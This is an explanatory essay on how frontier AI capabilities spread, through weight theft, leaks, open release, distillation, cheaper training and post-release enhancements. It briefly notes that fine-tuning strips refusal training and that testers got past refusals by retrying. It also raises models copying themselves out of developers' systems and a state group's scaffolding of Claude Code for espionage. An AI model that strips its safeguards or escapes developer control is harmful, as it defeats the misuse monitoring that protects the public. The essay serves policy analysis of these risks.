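# Capability proliferation as a safety risk: leaked and shared frontier AI systems after release

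## What proliferation is and why it is called a safety risk

Capability proliferation is the spread of a given level of AI capability to more actors, by whatever route. The word comes from arms control, where it refers to more states or groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Writers on AI governance borrowed it because they thought dangerous AI capabilities would also be harder to control in more hands. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, includes a "Proliferation Problem" among its reasons why the most capable AI models need their own rules. If a developer builds a model with dangerous capabilities, perhaps without knowing it, publication, theft or imitation could soon put those capabilities within reach of criminals and hostile governments, whom no regulator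 can supervise.

In the simplest case, proliferation is the spread of a file containing a model's weights. A modern AI model is a large neural network, a program that turns an input (such as a question) into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them by repeatedly adjusting each one in whatever direction makes the model's predictions slightly less wrong. RAND, an American research institute, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A model with 20 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

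Such a file is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models of 2023 at tens of millions of dollars. They noted that running a finished model is vastly cheaper, so far more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to make one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, treats having the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. That is nearly right. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said a thief might still lack the exact architecture (the layout of the network that the weights belong in) and enough understanding of machine learning to get the model running. He thought these gaps were minor compared with the work of producing the weights. The thief also needs hardware, since frontier models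 seldom run on a home computer.

### What a developer gives up with the file

The developer of a closed model keeps the model file on its own servers. Users send requests through an app or their own software, the developer's machines run the model, and users receive only the answer. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for anyone to download, and anyone with the necessary hardware can then run it.

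Nearly every safeguard against misuse depends on keeping the model closed, so that users can reach it only through the developer. The developer can log requests, look for suspicious patterns, and run classifiers, which are smaller models that flag and block dangerous questions or answers. It can also cap how much one customer uses, investigate abuse, ban accounts, repair a weakness soon after somebody finds it and, as a last resort, switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists much the same controls and points out that the developer loses all of them over any copy that someone has downloaded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, takes the same view. Release permanently ends four abilities that, according to AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, closed developers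 have and open ones lack: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model.

One safeguard is copied along with the weights. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this training stores the tendency to refuse in the weights themselves. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can remove that tendency with far less computing than the original training took. Researchers have tried to make models that resist such tampering, but AISI reports that a few dozen training examples and some minutes of work undo the existing methods. Sometimes an attacker doesn't even need to fine-tune the model. When AISI tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying the task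 a few times.

Anyone who has the weights can also compress the model to run on cheaper machines, build it into a program that acts on its own and can use other software, and share the result. They can do all this without the developer's consent, and the developer may never find out.

A developer that loses control of a copy of its model cannot regain it, but the loss is limited to that copy. After a theft, the developer can still police its own customers and has lost control only over the thief and anyone the thief shares the model with. After publication, it has lost control over everyone who uses the published model. A copy does not become more dangerous simply by existing for longer. If defences improve and the copy does not, a model that alarmed people at release may pose little danger five years later. Much of the long-term risk therefore depends on whether copies improve.

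The permanence of a release is more worrying because developers do not fully know what they are releasing. Anderljung and colleagues observe that testing cannot cover every task a general model might do, that users keep finding abilities developers missed, and that people may not learn how much containing a model mattered until it is already out. A developer that makes such a discovery can change a closed model's safeguards the same day, but with an open-weight model it can do little more than publish a warning.

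People also value open-weight models for this same property, and most of the benefits would be lost if a developer could recall its model at will. According to AISI, users can run an open-weight model privately without sending data back to its maker, adapt it to a specific task, pay only for computing, and build on it knowing that no provider can change or discontinue it. Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of AISI's own. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* adds service to neglected languages, independent auditing and less dependence on a few firms, and it proposes keeping weights open for all but its top tier of models.

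### Weights, access, methods and know-how

Capability can spread without anyone transferring a file. The ways it spreads differ in what the recipient gets and whether anyone can take it back.

Access to a model spreads whenever its developer opens an account for someone. The new user gets answers from the model on the developer's terms, and the developer can close the account at any time. This is the mildest form of proliferation, and most of the alarm is about other forms.

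Methods spread through papers, published code and conference talks. Recipients learn how to build a similar system but must still pay to build it. In November 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two years later, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, an outside group had reproduced it with much less training data and publicly released the result, OpenFold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect," in which more efficient training reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, so more actors can afford it. Even perfect security for model weights at every leading company could therefore only postpone the spread of a capability, because others could eventually train their own equivalent.

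Know-how is the expertise people carry in their heads, and it spreads mostly when they change jobs. How much a thief needs it depends on what was stolen. Early in 2022, intruders took confidential data from the chip designer Nvidia. Nova DasSarma, then responsible for security at the AI company Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that the thieves would struggle to profit, because turning designs into competitive chips takes rare engineers and specialised factories, and Nvidia would have moved on by the time they managed it. She thought the easiest way to beat Nvidia would be to hire its staff. Weights are nearly the opposite case, because they already contain the product of the know-how. Someone who has them needs little expertise to run the model. Improving it takes more, though how much more is disputed.

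### The argument in three claims

The case for treating the spread of weights as a safety issue, as well as a commercial loss, rests on three claims: delaying the spread gives safety work more time, an escaped copy does not stay at the capability level it had when it escaped, and each additional actor at the frontier makes it harder to agree on restraint. These claims are logically separate, so a person can reasonably accept one and doubt the others.

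Before large language models existed, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers published more. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, defined openness as the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific insights. His definition does not mention weights, but his reasoning applies to them somewhat more strongly. He argued that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. Weights are the product of that computing power and data, so publishing them gives away a good part of the advantage he expected the leaders to keep.

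Bostrom reasoned that openness would probably speed up AI development and so leave the world less time to prepare. He thought safety research might fall behind, because it was already fairly open and had less to gain from further openness than the rest of the field. He did not think the effect was large. AISI's preparation time is a different quantity, the period in which a dangerous capability exists only under safeguards, so that defenders with access to closed models can act before attackers have comparable tools. I think this notion would be easier to defend than Bostrom's if the period had not become so short. In July 2026, AISI put it at 4 to 7 months for hacking skills. Anderljung and colleagues had a similar idea when they compared withholding a frontier model to keeping a newly found software flaw quiet until the affected company can issue a patch.

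Bostrom and AISI describe two different periods, which people often conflate. Bostrom's lasts until somebody, anywhere, can build very advanced AI. AISI's starts when a capability first appears behind safeguards and ends when it appears without them. Keeping weights secret lengthens AISI's period more or less directly, but it lengthens Bostrom's only if outsiders would have used the weights to speed up their own research.

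The idea that people can improve a model after it leaks or is published came later, from experience with language models. Anderljung and colleagues collected the techniques known by 2023 for getting more out of a finished model. Users could fine-tune it on examples of a task, tell it to reason step by step, give it a calculator or a search engine, or build it into a larger program. Several of these techniques don't change the weights. A test on the day of release therefore measures what people can get out of a model at that date, and they may well get more out of it later. The developer of a closed model can test it again and tighten the safeguards, but has none left to tighten once the weights are published. Taking a system out of use is hard even when the developer still controls the weights.

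*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes a stronger version of this argument. It warns that stolen models, or models that copy themselves out of a developer's systems, could improve themselves or other systems without human help. The two versions need different evidence. It is well documented that people find new uses for old models, but self-improvement after an escape requires a model that can do AI research on its own and enough computing power to do it.

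Bostrom argues that in a tight race, a leading developer cannot stop to work on safety without handing the lead to someone less careful. He also argues that a large enough pool of competitors will contain at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that the larger the pool, the harder it is for all of them to coordinate.

In 2022, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* extended this concern from publication to theft. Its authors were Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI policy at GovAI, a research organisation. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities across many kinds of task, could threaten human survival. They expected governments to want AGI and to hack the organisations closest to building it. Ladish and Heim thought better security would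 lower the competitive pressure on those organisations and make it harder for "incautious or uncooperative actors" to develop AGI.

Most of their post is about how hard AI systems are to secure, and they do little more than assert the point about competitive pressure. The missing reasoning is easy to supply. A developer with a year's lead can use some of that time to be cautious. If it expects a rival to steal its work next month, it has no such lead, and stopping to run more tests looks pointless. But this is reasoning about incentives, and Ladish and Heim gave no example of a company that slowed down because its security was good.

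Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. He thought that outside researchers might be less prone than insiders to fool themselves about a system's safety, and that developers who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less reason to race. Publishing early, he thought, might also do little harm, since the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. He objected mainly to openness about science and code in the last stages before very advanced AI.

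### Two different harms

"Safety risk" here includes both misuse, where a person uses a model that works as intended to help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and careless development, where someone builds a system that nobody controls. In its summary of the DasSarma interview, 80,000 Hours distinguished the two by whether a general AI system shares its owner's goals. It said that spreading such a system early would be "risky and destabilising" if it shares those goals, and could be catastrophic, perhaps to the point of human extinction, if it does not.

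A few extra months are useful against misuse. Much of that work falls to people outside the AI companies, and they know roughly what it involves: patching software, tightening network security, and using the best closed models to look for vulnerabilities before attackers do. A few months may or may not matter for research on controlling very capable systems, which has no agreed list of tasks and no known completion date. AISI's figure for hacking skills doesn't show whether they will matter there.

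Improving an escaped copy of a model increases the risk of misuse once the copy can give an attacker real help, and small, cheap improvements could be enough to reach that point. It takes much more improvement to increase the risk that careless development produces an uncontrolled system. An old copy that improves more slowly than the frontier adds little to that risk, because the leading developers will reach any given level of capability first. The copy adds to the risk if its holder can keep pace with them, or is so much less careful that reaching the same level later is still dangerous.

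Finally, agreement among frontier developers matters almost entirely for careless development. It has little effect on a fraudster with a two-year-old model, who would not be party to it. The risk of careless development depends much less on how many people have a copy of some model than on how many can advance the frontier. The same events can therefore rank in opposite order for the two harms. If one well-funded rival secretly stole a leading model, that could do more to make a race uncontrollable than publishing a weaker model to a million hobbyists. For criminal misuse, the publication would probably be worse.

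## How frontier capability reaches more actors

Other actors can obtain a frontier model's weights through theft, a leak or deliberate publication. Competitors can also gain similar capability without the weights, either by training their own model on a frontier model's answers or by building an equivalent from scratch once training has become cheap enough.

### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Running a model is far cheaper, and the same report puts the cost of having one write about 750 words at less than half a cent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival state could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage by stealing a model's weights.

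Someone who steals a model gets only that model, without the training data, the code or the people who know why earlier attempts failed. To get its successor, the thief must break in again or learn to train models. The chips needed to run the stolen copy cost little for someone with a few hundred questions about a weapon, but they are a major expense for a national research programme.

For its study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

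| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for an easy target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
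| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one.

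*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a later attempt to turn the top security level into a detailed standard, assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They spend years on the operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard's main use case is a company close to automating AI research. A model stolen at that stage could do some of the work of researchers the thief doesn't have, and so help the thief develop more models.

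Outside estimates have put the companies' actual security at around SL3 since 2024. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most of them were between SL2 and SL3. He had by then left Anthropic to run Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

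Security may have improved between the last two estimates, or different people may have judged it differently. RAND warned that assessing real systems against its levels is difficult and even controversial, and companies have good reason to keep the details private. The estimates don't settle whether a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee could steal a frontier model. None of them puts any company at the level needed to stop a leading state determined to steal the weights. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier system and defend it against such a state.

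The companies promise little more in their published plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as recommending only SL2 for models that reach its first threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even though DeepMind thinks a leak of those weights "could be highly damaging." For models that automate AI research, DeepMind recommends SL4, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Nevo attributes this reluctance to companies' incentives, since a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft and falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget.

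According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert assessment, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. A theft could still have gone undetected or been kept secret. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the top-level state operations they knew about had never become public. An intelligence service that stole a model would have strong reasons to stay silent, whereas a criminal might reveal the theft by trying to sell the model.

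### Leaks, and the Mythos Preview incident

The best-known leak of a model's weights happened without a break-in at its developer, Meta. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, in early March, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan for anyone to download. Meta got some copies taken down, but others kept circulating. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

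RAND adds that there was arguably a second case. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. In both cases, the developer had already shared the file with people outside the company. Every approved recipient holds a complete copy, so the developer relies on all of them not to leak it.

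People who downloaded LLaMA received a raw model that Meta had not trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. It had no safeguards to remove, but making it useful took more work. Running the largest version also required better hardware than most hobbyists owned. The leak soon seemed less important because Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download in July 2023. The episode can't show how much damage a leak of a far more capable model would cause.

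In April 2026, outsiders gained access to a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted it to selected technology and security companies because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic feared misuse. According to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, members of a private online forum reached the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the limited release, with the help of a contractor's access. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly avoided using the model for cybersecurity work to avoid attracting attention, and claimed to have reached other unreleased Anthropic models too.

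According to these reports, the outsiders could use the model but did not get its weights. The model was still running under Anthropic's control, so the company could cut off their access once it knew. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond an outside vendor's environment. The incident was much less serious than a leak of the model would have been, but it still counts against any plan that relies on giving a dangerous model only to trusted defenders, since unauthorised users reportedly had access on the first day.

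### Deliberate release

When a company publishes a model's weights, the recipients get the same file a thief would get, but unlike a thief, they can use it openly. They can build products on it, exchange improvements and ask each other for help. Cloud companies can also host the model and rent it out by the hour, which matters because the best open-weight models are too large to run on ordinary computers.

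Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in mid-July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026). Stored at two bytes each, the weights would fill 5.6 terabytes, 140 times as much as the 20-billion-weight model that fits on a memory stick. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would need 1.4 terabytes, more than the working memory of any normal home machine. Anyone may download such a model, but most people will have to run it on somebody else's hardware. Moonshot itself stopped accepting new users within days of the launch because it had run out of computing power, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

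Developers who publish a model's weights do not normally publish the training data or the full training recipe. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can alter it, but could not repeat Moonshot's work from the weights alone. Open-weight models also usually fall short of the frontier. Closed models are more capable on average, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, although the lag is now a matter of months. Exame reports that in Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 came behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

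One company can undo the caution of all the others by publishing its model's weights, at least for capabilities up to that model's level. RAND observes that guarding particular copies of the model is then pointless. The newsletter Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says Chinese companies tend to publish their weights "for now, at least" and describes this as the way dangerous capabilities might reach non-state actors.

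### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it a great many questions, keeps the answers and trains another model on them. Engineers call the model that answers the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In the simplest kind of distillation, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity, summed over all the tokens in the teacher's answer:

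loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | question, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *y*ₜ is the token the teacher generated at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the student gave to that token, given the question and the earlier part of the answer. The loss falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's output. Developers train models on human writing in the same way, and only the text differs. People rarely write down every step of a long programming job, including the dead ends, but a frontier model will do so thousands of times if prompted.

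The developer of a distilled student model never sees the teacher's weights and learns only about the abilities it asks about. It also needs a reasonably strong model to start from and the computing power to train it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that models built this way are unlikely to retain the teacher's safeguards, although the student's developer could add its own.

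Distillation is an ordinary technique that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In that February 2026 post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said it had traced each campaign to a particular company "with high confidence." The requests concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, where Anthropic thought Claude had the largest lead.

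Anthropic said it caught the MiniMax campaign in progress, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If that account is right, a lagging developer can start learning from a frontier model almost as soon as customers can use it.

Anthropic also claimed that the rapid advances of these companies depend "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. It gave no measurement to support this, and the benefit can't be worked out from the number of exchanges. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 words each, they would total 300 million words, a tiny amount next to the trillions on which developers first train a large model. But a small amount of well-chosen material late in training can change a model's behaviour a good deal. Some of the requests that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek also had Claude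 grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades let a model learn from its own attempts as well as by imitation. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on the chips they can buy.

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the US government had information that the Chinese company Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. According to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026), he said Moonshot had built an internal platform to do this and had also obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Exame noted that Kratsios published no evidence.

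Moonshot's defenders pointed to the release dates. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who said that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. He joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

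K3's own answers provided evidence on the other side. The Insider reports that a screenshot circulated in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. It also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 did the same in a notable share of its answers.

Neither side's evidence settles much. The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly out of Fable's answers, but they don't rule out some late training on them. They also don't show whether K3 learned from older Claude models, which Moonshot had already used heavily if Anthropic's February account is correct. A model that calls itself Claude has almost certainly learned from text that Claude wrote, but that text could have come from a deliberate campaign or from the many Claude conversations people have posted online, and not necessarily from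 Fable. To find out how much distillation contributed, Moonshot would have to retrain K3 without the borrowed answers and compare the results, which no one else is in a position to do. Transformer, which favours tough measures against Chinese AI companies, concedes that nobody outside knows how much of K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry. According to the article, distillation helps developers keep selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to run, but it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. Documents of this kind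 are better evidence of how widely people distil than of how much a frontier developer such as Moonshot gains from it.

How far frontier companies can control the spread of capabilities depends partly on how much of their followers' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, frontier companies could slow followers by detecting and blocking distillation, and followers would find it hard to overtake the models they learn from. Blocking it would have little effect if followers rely on it only slightly. Distillation is also hard to block completely, because the useful answers a developer sells can be used to train a competitor's model.

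### Catching up as training gets cheaper

A follower can also reach the current frontier through its own efforts if it waits, because the cost of training a model to a given level falls over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown attribute this fall to chips that deliver more computing per dollar and methods that get more out of the same computing. They call the combined improvement an increase in compute efficiency and describe two effects. The access effect lets more actors afford to train a model to a given level. The performance effect lets actors, including the leaders, train better models than before for the same spending.

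A hypothetical example illustrates both effects. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training, a follower can afford $10 million, and training efficiency triples every year. The cost of training the leader's original model would fall to about $333 million after one year, $111 million after two, $37 million after three and $12 million after four. The follower could afford to train it a little over four years after the leader did. By then the leader, still spending $1 billion, could train with a hundred times as much effective computing as it did at the start, so the follower would still be behind by the same factor of 100.

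The follower's delay in years is ln *r* / ln *g*, where *r* is the leader's spending divided by the follower's and *g* is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If *r* = 100 and *g* = 3, the delay is 4.2 years. The delay stays constant as long as *r* does. It lengthens if the leader raises its budget faster than the follower, and shortens if efficiency improves faster.

The two effects create different safety problems. The leaders will usually encounter a dangerous capability first, which is why Pilz, Heim and Brown want large developers to test for new risks and share what they find. But the access effect eventually lets many others obtain the same capability. If a capability becomes dangerous at a certain level, such as enough knowledge to help a novice make a particular weapon, the leader's better models reduce the danger only if they can protect people against that capability.

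A developer that catches up in this way ends up with more than a thief does, because it has its own weights and the staff, data and methods to make the next model. It needs money, chips and time to do this, and it may repeat the leader's mistakes. Its model has only the safeguards it chooses to add.

The arithmetic above assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods, which is only partly true. Frontier companies keep many of their methods secret, so their efficiency may rise before anyone else's. Such secrets are hard to keep for long. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion to its study of weights, notes that insights about training are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A weights file of several terabytes is much easier to monitor. Leaders also gain an advantage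 when followers can't buy chips at the going price, which is roughly the position DeepSeek's chief executive has described. Those followers fall further behind than their budgets alone would suggest.

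## How a model gains ability without any change to its weights

A model's weights determine which tokens are likely to come next, given the text so far. Whoever runs the model decides everything else about the system, including what text the model receives, how much it may write, which other programs it can use, how many times to run it and which of its answers to keep. Anyone with a copy of the weights can change these choices at any time, and the same weights may then succeed at a task they failed before.

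The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. A few solved examples placed before a question show the model what sort of answer the user wants. Asking the model to reason step by step helps because it then does more computation before answering. It does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so a one-word answer to a hard problem leaves it very little computation to work with. If it writes out intermediate results first, each later step can also build on the earlier ones.

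Tools make up for things a neural network does badly. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a sum or a search phrase, a program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input before the model continues writing. A calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers correctly every time, and a search engine supplies facts from after the model's training.

A scaffold is software that organizes a model's work on a task. Typically, it gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far, and prompts it for the next action. The scaffold carries out that action, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again, perhaps hundreds of times. Since a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold may replace the older part of the record with a summary. More elaborate scaffolds run several copies of the model, some of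 which check the work of others. A model running in a loop like this is called an agent.

Users can also run the model many times and pick the best answer. Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

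1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The extra attempts are only useful to someone who can recognise a success. A programmer can do this by running each candidate program against a set of tests. When a question has no such check, people take the most common answer or have another model rate the candidates, and both methods sometimes pick a wrong answer.

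More attempts bring diminishing returns because the model soon solves the easier tasks. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success per attempt on half of a set of tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. It will solve about 26% of the tasks with one attempt each, 55% with ten and 82% with a hundred. The first nine extra attempts add 29 percentage points, and the next ninety add 27. Extra attempts don't help with tasks on which the model has no chance of success.

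The last method is to let a single attempt run for longer. Like repeated attempts, this uses more inference compute, the computing needed to run a model. In a long attempt, the model can learn from its mistakes, but it can also keep repeating the same steps without making progress, which a fresh start avoids.

### The compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say whether ten extra points on a maths test represent more progress than ten extra points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to improve performance as much as the enhancement did. The procedure has four steps:

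1. Train a model with an amount of computing *C*, used as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance *p* without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same *C* that does have the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

Here *p* is a score, not the probability of success used above. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the model's score on the given benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as much as training with five times the computing would have.

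Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, rather than training models themselves. In each case, the larger model's training compute is a lower bound for *C*′.

One example is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion weights that could use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and had no tools, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. Toolformer's original training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and GPT-3's took about 3.1 × 10²³. To match Toolformer without tools, a developer would therefore have needed more computing than GPT-3 took, so *C*′/*C*, the ratio of that computing to Toolformer's original training, is more than about 20. Teaching Toolformer to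 use the tools took about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1% of its original training.

On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 7 times as much compute, but on translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it could call a translation tool.

Toolformer learned to call its tools through fine-tuning, which changed its weights slightly. Developers now commonly train models to use tools before release, so a later user often only has to connect one. Several of the other enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined need no training.

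| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| An agent that explores alternative solutions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |
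| A million attempts in place of a thousand | over 100 on programming contests | none | 1,000 |
| A calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| A trained checker that picks from 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, while the one-time cost was typically below 1% of the original training cost. Enhancements that leave the weights unchanged have no upfront cost, but they multiply the computing needed for each answer. The extra computing matters much less to someone who wants one working attack than to a company with millions of customers, for which it matters a great deal.

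These figures are rough, as Davidson and colleagues explain at length. The Toolformer example is among the weaker ones, because Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families, and the calculation attributes the effects of all their other differences to the tools. The figure for step-by-step reasoning is probably too high, because it comes from a comparison with a large Google model that was undertrained for its size, and later models showed smaller gains. Researchers also tend to publish results on benchmarks where their method does well. A very large gain can mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. One of the paper's extrapolations gives a gain of 1,200,000 for a maths model, and Davidson and colleagues consider estimates of that kind implausible. If a task is impossible for any model without tools, the ratio is meaningless.

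The gains also do not simply multiply. If they did, solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and the agent in the table would together give 26 × 9 × 10, or more than 2,300, which is implausible. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. They also left open whether there is a ceiling on what all possible enhancements could add to one model, which matters when deciding whether to publish its weights.

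### Inference, systems and assets

The 2023 estimates are for models that mostly answered immediately unless prompted to reason. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning by default, so a model released today already has much of the gain that used to require a clever prompt. This training also made models better at using extra running time.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take account of this change. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model, meaning the model as it stands after its developer's usual training. They distinguish three kinds:

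- *Inference gain* comes from spending more computing when the model runs.
- *Systems gain* comes from what people add to the model, including tools, scaffolds and elaborate prompts. It also covers fine-tuning for a narrow use, which does change the weights.
- *Asset gain* comes from something that the model's developer and testers do not have, such as classified data, government expertise or special hardware.

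They cite two open models as examples of inference gain. Qwen3-4B, which has only about 4 billion weights, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used recursive self-aggregation, a technique in which the model writes many candidate solutions and repeatedly merges groups of them into better ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Both cases count against the hope that closed models will stay ahead of open ones, but the second is weak evidence about the effect of running time, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 differ in many ways besides the number of tokens they use.

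One example of systems gain is Big Sleep, in which Google combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It has been described as the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. In another example, from autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic reported that it had disrupted the group's espionage campaign, which no developer could have done if the group had run its own copy of an open-weight model.

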